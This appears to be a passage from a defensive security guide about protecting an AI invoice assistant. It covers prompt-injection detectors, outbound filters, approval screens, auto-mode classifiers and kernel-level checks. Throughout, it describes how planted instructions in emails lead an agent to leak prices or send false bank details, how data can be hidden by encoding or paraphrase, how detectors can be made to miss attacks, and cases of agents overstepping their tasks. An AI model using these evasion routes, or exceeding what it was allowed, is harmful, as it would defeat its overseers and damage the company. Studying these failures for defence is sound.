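False alarms can also bury the real ones. Take a large company whose agents receive 100,000 tool outputs a day, of which 10 contain attacks. Its detector has 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of attacks, and a 1% false-positive rate:

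- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is a real attack. Someone spending a minute on each alert would need about 17 hours a day to find nine of the ten attacks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alerts a day, which one person could check. Raising recall to 100% would catch only one more attack. For this company, fewer false alarms matter more than slightly better detection, as long as the other controls can contain the occasional missed attack.

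### Why detectors miss attacks

The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but 2.1% on AgentDojo, at the same false-positive rate. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested PIGuard on BIPIA's emails and tables and judged it effective, so a team relying on that paper might have chosen it for an agent where it would miss almost every attack. Across all 15 detectors, Liu found essentially no relation between the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only a weak one between the rankings on the two agent tests.

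PIGuard's training data, which includes 1,116 full BIPIA examples, explains much of the gap. The attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test did not appear in that data, but they came from the same generator as the training examples and were embedded in the same kinds of document.

In the τ-bench test, having seen an attack as a short prompt in training didn't help PIGuard catch it inside a tool output. Liu took the test's attacks from a set of 62, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of these as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, whose developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, did best on both agent tests. Liu found none of the attacks from those tests in the five training sources checked.

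Most detectors also did poorly on some types of attack. BIPIA includes injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, and every approach except PIGuard missed most of them. Those may matter little to an accounts department. Injections that change how the agent answers the user's question are more worrying, and one judge model caught only 1% of them. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions and tasks, so it might have caught more with a different question.

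On the agent tests, the two judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks, which was useful but below the best classifiers. All of these figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Liu chose the 1% thresholds on the same harmless text used for the test, and the attacks were fixed templates, while a real attacker can adapt to the detector. Both agent tests are also simulations, and Liu couldn't include closed commercial detectors.

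### Harmless text about security

Emails from suppliers of security software may discuss passwords, attacks and instructions for AI systems. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how often detectors block harmless text of this kind. They took 872 prompts on these subjects from public collections and had another 600 written to look like attacks but be harmless. Two people labelled a sample of 200 of these prompts as harmless or not, the second without seeing the first's labels or any detector's results. They agreed on 199, and the first labelled 197 harmless.

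The best detector that Shire and Kim trained scored 0.988 out of 1 on an ordinary test, on a measure that combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct. But it also blocked 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test, yet flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

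Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept the ordinary score above 0.95 while blocking 10% or less of the harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest average block rate they reached was 22.6%. In one run, about a third of all the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so the detector was wrong about them with high confidence. Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but reduced them much less on prompts from public collections.

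These prompts are a stress test, and a typical supplier's email would cause far fewer false alarms. But ordinary wording can still trigger one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work in which detectors flagged harmless prompts for words such as "ignore" or "system". Suppliers who send a corrected invoice often ask the recipient to ignore the previous one.

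### Filtering what goes out

Outbound filters, often sold as data-loss prevention, check the agent's tool arguments and answers for personal data and secrets. Pattern matching works fairly well for account numbers and for many passwords or keys for software services, because they have a recognisable form. Names and addresses usually need a trained classifier. LLM Guard, the toolkit presented in Protect AI's *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy*, has scanners that anonymise personal data and redact secrets.

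The same data can be fine in one email and a leak in another. Acme's account number belongs in a reply to Acme but not in one to Birch, and a filter that only matches the format of an account number would flag both. The filter has to look up whose number it is. Otherwise it will redact the number even when Acme has asked the department to confirm it.

It's often better to redact data before the model reads it. If `read_invoice` removes bank details before returning its result, the model never receives them from the invoice, so it can't leak them later, whatever an attacker asks.

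The negotiated prices are harder to protect because they look like any other numbers. The department could give the filter a list of them, but a price of 4.20 would match many harmless messages. An attacker can also tell the agent to disguise the data. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, turns "4.20" into `NC4yMA==`. A filter can decode Base64 before matching, but the attacker can choose another encoding, such as spelling the number backwards or varying the spaces between words. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that both guardrails and data-loss scanners let through a message that hides a key in its whitespace.

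The agent can also get confidential information past a filter by paraphrasing it, without encoding anything. "Birch charges us about a fifth less than you do" gives Acme the information it wants but contains no prices. A judge model might flag this sentence, but it would need the confidential price list to confirm the leak, which creates another copy to protect. The agent could also spread the information over several emails that each look harmless. Reader labels handle these cases better because they track the data's source regardless of the wording.

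Links and images need a different approach because their web addresses can carry data. It's hard to tell whether an address such as `elsewhere.example/logo.png?d=NC4yMA==` hides something, so the filter can strip all images and every link to a site that isn't on an approved list. EchoLeak got past a link filter and ForcedLeak used an outdated entry on an approved list, so it's safer still to show the assistant's answers as plain text, which loads no images.

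### Setting the threshold

A filter acts on a text that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of the attacks in one of Liu's AgentDojo tests but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1% reduced the share of attacks caught to 0.5%, so changing the threshold would not make the filter useful for that agent.

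The department can start by deciding how many harmless tasks it will let the detector stop. If it accepts 2% and each task has four outputs, the per-task formula gives a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per output. The department then runs the detector on several thousand of its own harmless tool outputs and picks the threshold that flags 0.5% of them. Finally, it plants attacks in similar outputs and counts how many the detector catches at that threshold. If the detector catches too few, the department needs a different one, because lowering the threshold would stop more than 2% of harmless tasks.

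The department should repeat this whenever the detector changes. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold copied from an earlier version or another company could be badly wrong.

A filter can also use two thresholds. It blocks content that scores above the higher one, passes content that scores below the lower one, and sends the rest to a slower judge or a person. Akinrele and Gowda recommend considering deferral when a detector isn't confident enough to block on its own. LlamaFirewall's scanner for insecure code similarly settles about 90% of cases with a fast check in under 70 ms and sends the rest to a deeper check that can take more than 300 ms.

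### When the filter fails

When a detector crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, a filter that fails closed blocks the text, and one that fails open lets it through. The invoice assistant's filter for outgoing email should fail closed, because nobody can recall a leaked price list and a reply can usually wait. Incoming email can wait in a queue until the detector recovers. Failing open makes more sense for a filter that only adds warnings, provided firm rules still limit what the agent can do.

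An attacker may be able to make the detector fail, for example by sending an enormous email that causes it to time out. A time limit can also be too short even for a detector that is usually fast. In Corll's test, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 usually took 49 ms, but a 300 ms limit would have cut off more than 5% of checks. Under a fail-open policy, the text in those checks would have gone through unscanned.

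Some detectors let text through unchecked without reporting an error. Many of those in Liu's study accept only 512 tokens, roughly a page, and by default ignore the rest, so an attacker could put a malicious instruction on the second page. The harness can prevent this by splitting long texts into overlapping pieces and scanning each one, though every extra piece adds delay and another chance of a false alarm.

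Even a filter that works as intended won't stop a persistent attacker. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's main test, so ten independent attempts would give an attacker about an 86% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who could test emails against the detector beforehand might need only one attempt.

Filters still catch crude attacks that people copy from the internet and send to thousands of addresses. An outbound filter can also catch honest mistakes, such as the assistant putting Birch's account number in a reply to Acme, because no one is trying to disguise the data. The department can also learn from a flagged email that someone is targeting it, even if the email would have done no harm. These benefits don't justify restoring the assistant's access to the price spreadsheet or letting it email any address.

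## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An email can pass every rule and filter and still be wrong. For example, a polite reply might give Acme new bank details for the department that actually belong to a fraudster. A clerk might catch this, because the clerk knows the department hasn't changed banks. But a clerk who has to approve every email may stop reading them, so the department has to decide which actions are worth interrupting someone for.

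### Sorting the actions

The department can ask four questions about each action:

- Can someone undo it, and would anyone notice in time?
- Does it reach anyone outside the company?
- How sensitive is the data it uses?
- How much could the company lose?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world.

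The harness can run an action without approval if the action stays inside the company and is easy to undo. If an action has a small effect outside the company that someone can correct, the harness can run it and list it in a daily report. The harness should hold an action that could do serious, lasting harm until a person approves it, and block any action that the job never requires.

Using "ask" for that last group too is risky, as Yan's study shows. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private data, so choosing "never" for that would not have interfered with any of them, but 23 people chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read their bank transactions and private messages, they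 approved 32 of the 46 requests.

For the invoice assistant, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Data | Possible loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's own invoice | Nothing to undo | Inside | That supplier's | Low | Run |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Inside | That supplier's | Low | Run |
| Send a standard reply with a payment date | A second email can correct it | Outside | That supplier's | Low | Run and report |
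| Send a reply in the assistant's own words | No | Outside | Could include anything it has read | High | Hold for approval |
| Email the price spreadsheet | No | Outside | Confidential | High | Never |
| Permanently delete an email | No | Inside | Company records | Medium | Never |

The standard reply needs a new, narrow tool, such as `send_payment_date(invoice)`. Ordinary software takes the date from the accounts system, puts it into a fixed text and sends it to the supplier's address on record. An attacker can't add bank details because the model doesn't write the text. Without this tool, the harness would have to hold every reply for approval, since the policy engine can't check the meaning of an email's body. The department could still hold standard replies about very large invoices.

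### What the clerk needs to see

Suppose the fraudster's email has led the assistant to draft the reply with false bank details. The harness holds it, and the clerk gets one of these two requests:

| | Vague request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Reply to Acme about its refund" | Send an email to `accounts@acme.example`, with no copies |
| Content | Not shown | The full text, including the new bank details, and any attachment |
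| Origin | Not shown | The bank details came from an outside email and don't match the company's records |
| Relevant rule | Not shown | "Only give suppliers bank details from the company's records" |

The vague request is accurate, and a busy clerk would probably approve it. Coding agents make similar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

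Checking an action's exact arguments may not be enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and whose user lets it send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent save every invoice line in a new file, and the agent then asks for approval to email that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that the email would break the user's instruction.

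Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each, who made 960 decisions in total:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
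| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the last two screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, and a clerk who almost never sees an unsafe request may do worse.

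### Binding the approval to the action

An approval protects the company only if the harness then does exactly what the clerk approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the details from a trusted record of the call, not from the agent's description, and checking again if the arguments change. The invoice assistant's harness could do this in five steps:

1. It freezes the proposed call and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content does. The hash covers every recipient, the text and the contents of any attachment.
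2. It records the facts behind the decision, such as whether the invoice is in dispute.
3. It shows the request on a page that the agent can't edit or operate, and that requires the clerk's own login.
4. If the clerk approves, it creates an approval that works once and expires after, say, an hour.
5. Just before sending, it computes the hash again and fetches the current facts. If anything has changed, the approval lapses and the clerk gets a new request.

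If the hash covered only the attachment's name, the agent could replace the file after the clerk had read it. The agent could also send the same email again if the approval worked more than once.

Even if the agent can't edit the approval page, it still supplies the email text shown there. The page should therefore display that text as plain text in a marked box, separate from the harness's own labels. Otherwise, a line in a hostile email, such as "Checked by Finance, safe to send", could look like part of the page.

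Refusals also need a clear scope. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. For example, a clerk who rejects a reply may only want different wording, or may have spotted a fraud and want the harness to end the task.

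### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on how people handle a stream of approval requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject, but users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

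A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned is more convincing. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, but it seems unlikely that the true refusal rate is high enough to be a good result.

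Even people who review an agent's code carefully often approve its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the dangers may not help much.

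Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Fatigue is only part of the problem, though. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions each, including seven about actions that went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. For another group, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven. That group approved 46.1% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Some of the extra actions probably seemed useful. A clerk might likewise approve an early payment to a friendly supplier without having the authority to do so, which is why the request should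 show the relevant rule.

### Letting a model approve routine actions

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code gives most of these decisions to a model. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the current project run without review. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

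According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Estimates of how often the classifier is wrong vary widely. Anthropic published its own figures and worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on artificial attacks. Ji and colleagues tested the classifier independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately varied requests, many of them vague, for jobs such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service.

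| Who measured it | What they tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its task | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not measured |
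| Apollo Research with Anthropic | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions from their test requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Ji and colleagues' requests often left the user's wishes unclear, and the classifier is weak in such cases.

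Part of the 81% also came from actions that never reached the classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) puts these at 36.8% of the total. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues ran their test before Anthropic announced its improvements in August, so the current version may do better.

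Another test of auto mode provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average.

### More prompts, a model reviewer or tighter limits

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

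Approval prompts make sense when a decision depends on something no system records, such as a phone call in which Acme agreed to a discount. They work best when they are rare and the person has time to read them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode.

A model reviewer can check thousands of actions without fatigue. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. A model reviewer suits a coding agent whose commands can't be predicted and whose user would otherwise turn off approval prompts. But it can misjudge what the user agreed to, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using it in an isolated environment.

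Tighter limits on what an agent can do mean that people have fewer actions to approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because Claude could run commands freely within fixed boundaries. These limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but someone has to set them up, and they block some useful work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying only on prompts or safeguards in the model.

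The invoice assistant wouldn't get the same 84% reduction from a sandbox, because it mostly sends emails and a sandbox can't distinguish good emails from bad ones. It could instead send standard replies to routine queries without approval. Suppose it handles 300 queries a day. A clerk who spent 33 seconds on each reply, roughly the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen, would need about two and three-quarter hours to approve them all. If 80% of the queries only ask for a payment date and get a standard reply, the clerk has 60 replies left to read, which takes about 33 minutes. A model reviewer could flag suspicious passages in those 60, but the clerk should still decide whether to send them.

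## Choosing where in the system the checks run

A rule, a filter or an approval page can stop only the actions that reach it. If the assistant can run shell commands, the harness can check a command that starts a program but not the network connections that the program then opens. No rule is applied to those connections, and nobody is asked to approve them.

A check's coverage, the range of an agent's actions that pass through it, depends mostly on where the check runs. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares a network gateway, the harness's own permission system, a policy engine inside the agent's process, and the operating-system kernel. None of the four covers every action, and the kernel covers the most but provides the least information about each one.

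### What each position can see

A gateway between the harness and the tool servers receives the whole request, including the tool's name and arguments, and can change the response before it reaches the model. One gateway can serve every agent in a company, and developers mainly have to route each agent's tool traffic through it. But it can't check traffic that isn't routed through it, and it has little information about the session unless the harness provides it.

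Even with a gateway, some checks need code in the agent. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points in an agent's run where a policy can apply, from start-up to shutdown. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) matches the open-source agentgateway to four of them, the points before and after each model call and each tool call. Code inside the agent has to cover the other four. A gateway that handles only model traffic covers less. Amazon Web Services says that its Bedrock Guardrails check a model's prompts and responses, while an agent's exchanges with tools fall outside those checks.

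The harness's permission system has access to the tool's name, its arguments and the earlier steps of the session. It usually comes with the harness, so the main work is configuring it for each agent. For example, OpenAI's kit for building agents can check the arguments and results of a function tool, and can pause before a shell command or a sensitive MCP action. However, a permission system checks only the text of a shell command, so it can't track what a script does once it starts.

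A policy engine inside the agent's process is a library that runs just before each tool call. It receives the exact argument values and any other information the developer passes to it. Developers have to add it to each agent, and it shares a process with the software it is supposed to control. *AgentKernel* (2026), which presents a competing design, makes this objection to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of Python packages that run in the agent's process. A faulty or malicious tool in the same process might interfere with the engine, but it couldn't easily reach a gateway on another machine.

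The kernel is the part of the operating system that opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for other software. On Linux, administrators can attach small checking programs to these operations with a technology called eBPF. The checks cover scripts and child processes, whichever tool started them. They have access to file paths, network addresses and which process started which, but not to the content of a message or the tool call that produced it, so they cannot distinguish an email with false bank details from a correct one. The checks also have to run on the agent's own machine, which may be impossible when a vendor hosts the agent.

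Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ActPlane* how many rules the kernel could enforce, using 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. About 45% depended only on file, process or network operations, 38% required reading file contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style. ActPlane, their kernel-level policy engine, detected 77.2% of 114 rule violations, while three checks on tool calls, including one based on FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%. The comparison favoured kernel-level checks because two-thirds of the violations were deliberately placed inside scripts or other files. ActPlane slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules, and slowed a much heavier job, building Linux, by up to 8.4% with 100 rules.

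### guardscope: 15 paths from a decision to its effect

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. They then worked out which paths each of eight designs would check:

- No enforcement
- A plain gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol
- The same gateway, with all other outbound connections blocked
- A gateway with outbound blocking that also handles local tool servers
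- Harness permissions
- Harness permissions plus a gateway
- An in-process policy engine
- A kernel-level control

In the table, "full gateway" means the design with outbound blocking and local tool servers. The harness column also applies to the in-process engine and to the combination of harness permissions and a gateway, because Toyoda and colleagues give all three the same results. "Depends" means the result varies with the set-up.

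| Path | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | Checked | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Checked |
| Program started by the harness | No | No | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | No | Prevented | No | Checked |
| Request to another service on the same machine | No | No | No | Checked |
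| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server through its input and output | No | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server through another local channel | No | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that calls a tool server itself | Depends | Depends | No | Checked |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
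| Job handed to a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Program that continues after its tool call ends | No | No | No | Checked |
| Effect of the model's output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Checked |
| MCP request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Checked |

A plain gateway is certain to check one path, while harness permissions are certain to check five and the kernel 13. Yet gateways were the largest group of products that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

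None of the designs outside the kernel checks these five paths: operations by the harness process itself, requests to other local services, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests from a tool server. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining these designs gives a company more detail about the same actions but no more coverage. That is true of these five paths, but combining designs can add coverage on others. For example, according to their own analysis, a suitably configured gateway can check a call that one tool makes to another tool server, while harness permissions can't.

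The entry for operations that the harness process performs itself is also debatable. The paper's example is Claude Code's file-editing tools. A harness that asks for permission before running such a tool has checked the edit, so the correct entry probably varies by product.

### Comparing a control's records with the kernel's

A control's own log can't reveal what the control missed. guardscope therefore compares the log with a separate record of what happened on the machine:

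1. It reads the control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check.
2. It sets up an agent with one of the eight designs and sends an action that the policy must refuse. The test continues only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal.
3. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent harness. No language model takes part, so the actions are the same every time.
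4. It collects the control's decisions and compares them with records from Tracee, a sensor that watches the kernel and that the control can't alter.
5. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed (carried out without a check) or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block. A refusal counts only if the kernel records confirm that the action had no effect.

Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers, some over HTTP and some local. The other eight were file writes, program starts, access to credentials and two direct network connections.

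The plain gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking outbound traffic also prevented the two direct connections, and routing the local tool servers through the gateway let it check their calls too. The harness and in-process designs checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. The harness process started programs itself, without a tool call, so missing those starts doesn't mean that harness permissions would miss an ordinary shell command.

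Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane for the kernel position. It checked seven actions, allowing six and killing one program as it started. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls and one network message, whose protocol falls in a documented gap in ActPlane's coverage. A kernel control could check 13 paths if it watched every relevant operation, but ActPlane did not watch them all.

ActPlane was also hard to install. It loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying. On that version, it ran in a mode that can kill a process after an operation but can't block the operation beforehand. Companies considering a kernel control should test it on the exact systems they use.

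The designs had almost no misses in common. Harness permissions would have checked the seven tool calls, ActPlane would have checked the other seven actions, and outbound blocking would have prevented the remaining network message. Together they would cover all 15, although the study didn't run that combination.

These 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls through input and output, operations by the harness process, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11, including every result marked "depends", come from analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths with help from two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

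"Checked" also doesn't mean "correctly decided". Like LeanGuard's proof, a coverage score doesn't show that the rules are the right ones.

### Microsoft Foundry's four intervention points

Guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry can scan an agent's input, tool calls, tool responses and output, but coverage can vary between tools. According to Microsoft, the guardrails apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service, not to other agents that a company registers on the platform.

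The two tool scans also have no effect on unsupported tools, even when an administrator has turned the scans on. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed eight supported tools, including SharePoint, Bing search, Azure Functions and services connected through OpenAPI, a standard way of describing a web service. The list did not include MCP servers. If the accounts department connected its mail service through MCP, a supplier's email could reach the model without a scan of the tool response. Connecting the same service through OpenAPI might close the gap, but the department should confirm this by planting a harmless test attack in an email.

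When a scan blocks a tool call, the agent stops until it receives more user input. This suits a chat assistant, but an assistant that works through a mailbox unattended could leave suppliers waiting until someone notices that it has stopped.

Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. A task with one request, four tool calls, four tool responses and one answer passes through ten of these points, which together add about half a second to one second.

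### The invoice assistant with a shell and a local tool server

Suppose the accounts department runs its own gateway, and the assistant reaches the mail server through it. To save time, a developer has set up `read_invoice` as a local tool server, a program that the harness starts on its own machine. The developer has also added a shell so that the assistant can convert scanned invoices to text. This is what each position could see:

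| Action | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel, if it watches the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls `send_email` | Recipient and full text | Recipient, full text and earlier steps | A connection to the gateway |
| It calls `read_invoice` | Nothing | Invoice number and earlier steps | The file that the local server opens |
| It runs a command to convert a scan | Nothing | The command | Each program started and file opened |
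| The converter contacts a website | Nothing | Nothing | The address |
| The converter keeps running after the command ends | Nothing | Nothing | Its later file and network operations |

Only one of the five actions passes through the gateway. Its log would contain every `send_email` call, so it would still look complete to someone interested only in email.

The department can fix most of this by changing the set-up. It can put the `read_invoice` server behind the gateway, and replace the shell with a narrow tool that accepts one attachment and returns its text. It can run the converter in a separate sandbox with no network access, and have the operating system shut the sandbox down after each file.

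### Combining positions and closing the remaining routes

The company should check each action at a point in the system where the facts its rule depends on are available. A rule about an email's recipient or an invoice number belongs in the harness or at the gateway, where the tool call's arguments are visible. A rule about which files a script may open belongs in the kernel or the sandbox. If a route can't be checked anywhere in the system, the company should remove or block it.

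If a rule protects against serious harm, at least one check that enforces it should run outside the agent's process. For example, the gateway could enforce the recipient rule for `send_email` even if the harness also does. The gateway should then be the only component that holds the mail credentials, so that the mail service refuses any request that bypasses it.

Some systems use information from more than one point in a single check. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that pauses system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before they take effect. If preset rules or earlier decisions don't settle a call, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and necessary, based on the user's task and the current tool call. In one test, a tool advertised as checking a code change also tried to delete a system file. The tool call looked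 ordinary, but AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and the agent finished its work. A monitor that reacted only after each operation also recognised the deletion, but too late to save the file.

AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6% across 340 attacks, without reducing task completion. It added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task, a delay that a coding agent working for several minutes can tolerate. But the agent also needs fixed limits, because a model still makes the difficult decisions and about one attack in ten succeeded.

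Egress control is the most useful of these limits because it works no matter which program opens a connection. The sandbox blocks all outbound traffic except through the gateway, and the gateway applies its own allowlist. *Grimlock* (2026) describes a way to force a sandbox's traffic through a proxy from the kernel, without changes to the agent's code. *Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine, where a firewall rule redirects all outbound traffic to a proxy. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to read it, so the virtual machine must trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy then handles passwords and confidential text, so it needs as much protection as the mail server.

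Forced egress covers only network traffic. Khan (2026) notes in *Stop Means Stop* that a malicious tool could still use shared files, shared memory or local communication between programs. If the assistant's sandbox shares a folder with a program that has open network access, data can pass through the folder to that program and out to the network. The sandbox should therefore share with other software only the folders, local services and schedulers that the task needs.

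With these changes, the invoice assistant probably doesn't need a kernel-level policy engine. It has no shell, all its tool calls go through the gateway, and its sandbox has no other way out. The case for one is stronger for a coding agent, which has to run programs that nobody has reviewed.

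## Logging what the agent does and responding to trouble

Some harmful actions will get past every check. The department then has to find out what the assistant did, stop it and repair the damage, which it can do only from records the system made at the time. Software can also use these records to raise an alarm while a session is still running.

### What a trace must hold

Suppose the fraudster's planted instruction works, and a tired clerk approves the reply that gives Acme false bank details for refunds. A week later Acme asks whether its refund arrived, and the department has received nothing. An investigator would need these things from the trace:

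| What to record | What it lets the investigator do |
|---|---|
| The person or event that started the session, and the agent's own identity | Separate the assistant's actions from the clerk's |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions, tools and policy | Find out which rules applied that day |
| Every text the model received, with its source | Find the planted instruction, and other sessions that read it |
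| Every tool call, including refused ones, with exact arguments and result | Establish what happened and what the agent tried to do |
| Each check's decision and reason | Tell a wrong decision from a missing or broken check |
| Each approval, with the exact content the person saw | Find out whether the clerk had the facts |

If the harness compacts a long conversation into a shorter version, the trace should keep both the original text and the shortened version. Otherwise nobody could confirm an explanation like Summer Yue's, that her agent lost its instruction to wait during compaction.

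Here is an invented record for the fraudulent email. The harness had filed the task under Acme because the fraudster quoted an Acme invoice.

```
{
  "record": 48213,  "time": "2026-11-03T10:21:43Z",
  "session": "inv-7f3a",  "step": 3,
  "started_by": "email 5521",  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "model": "example-model-4",  "instructions": "v14",
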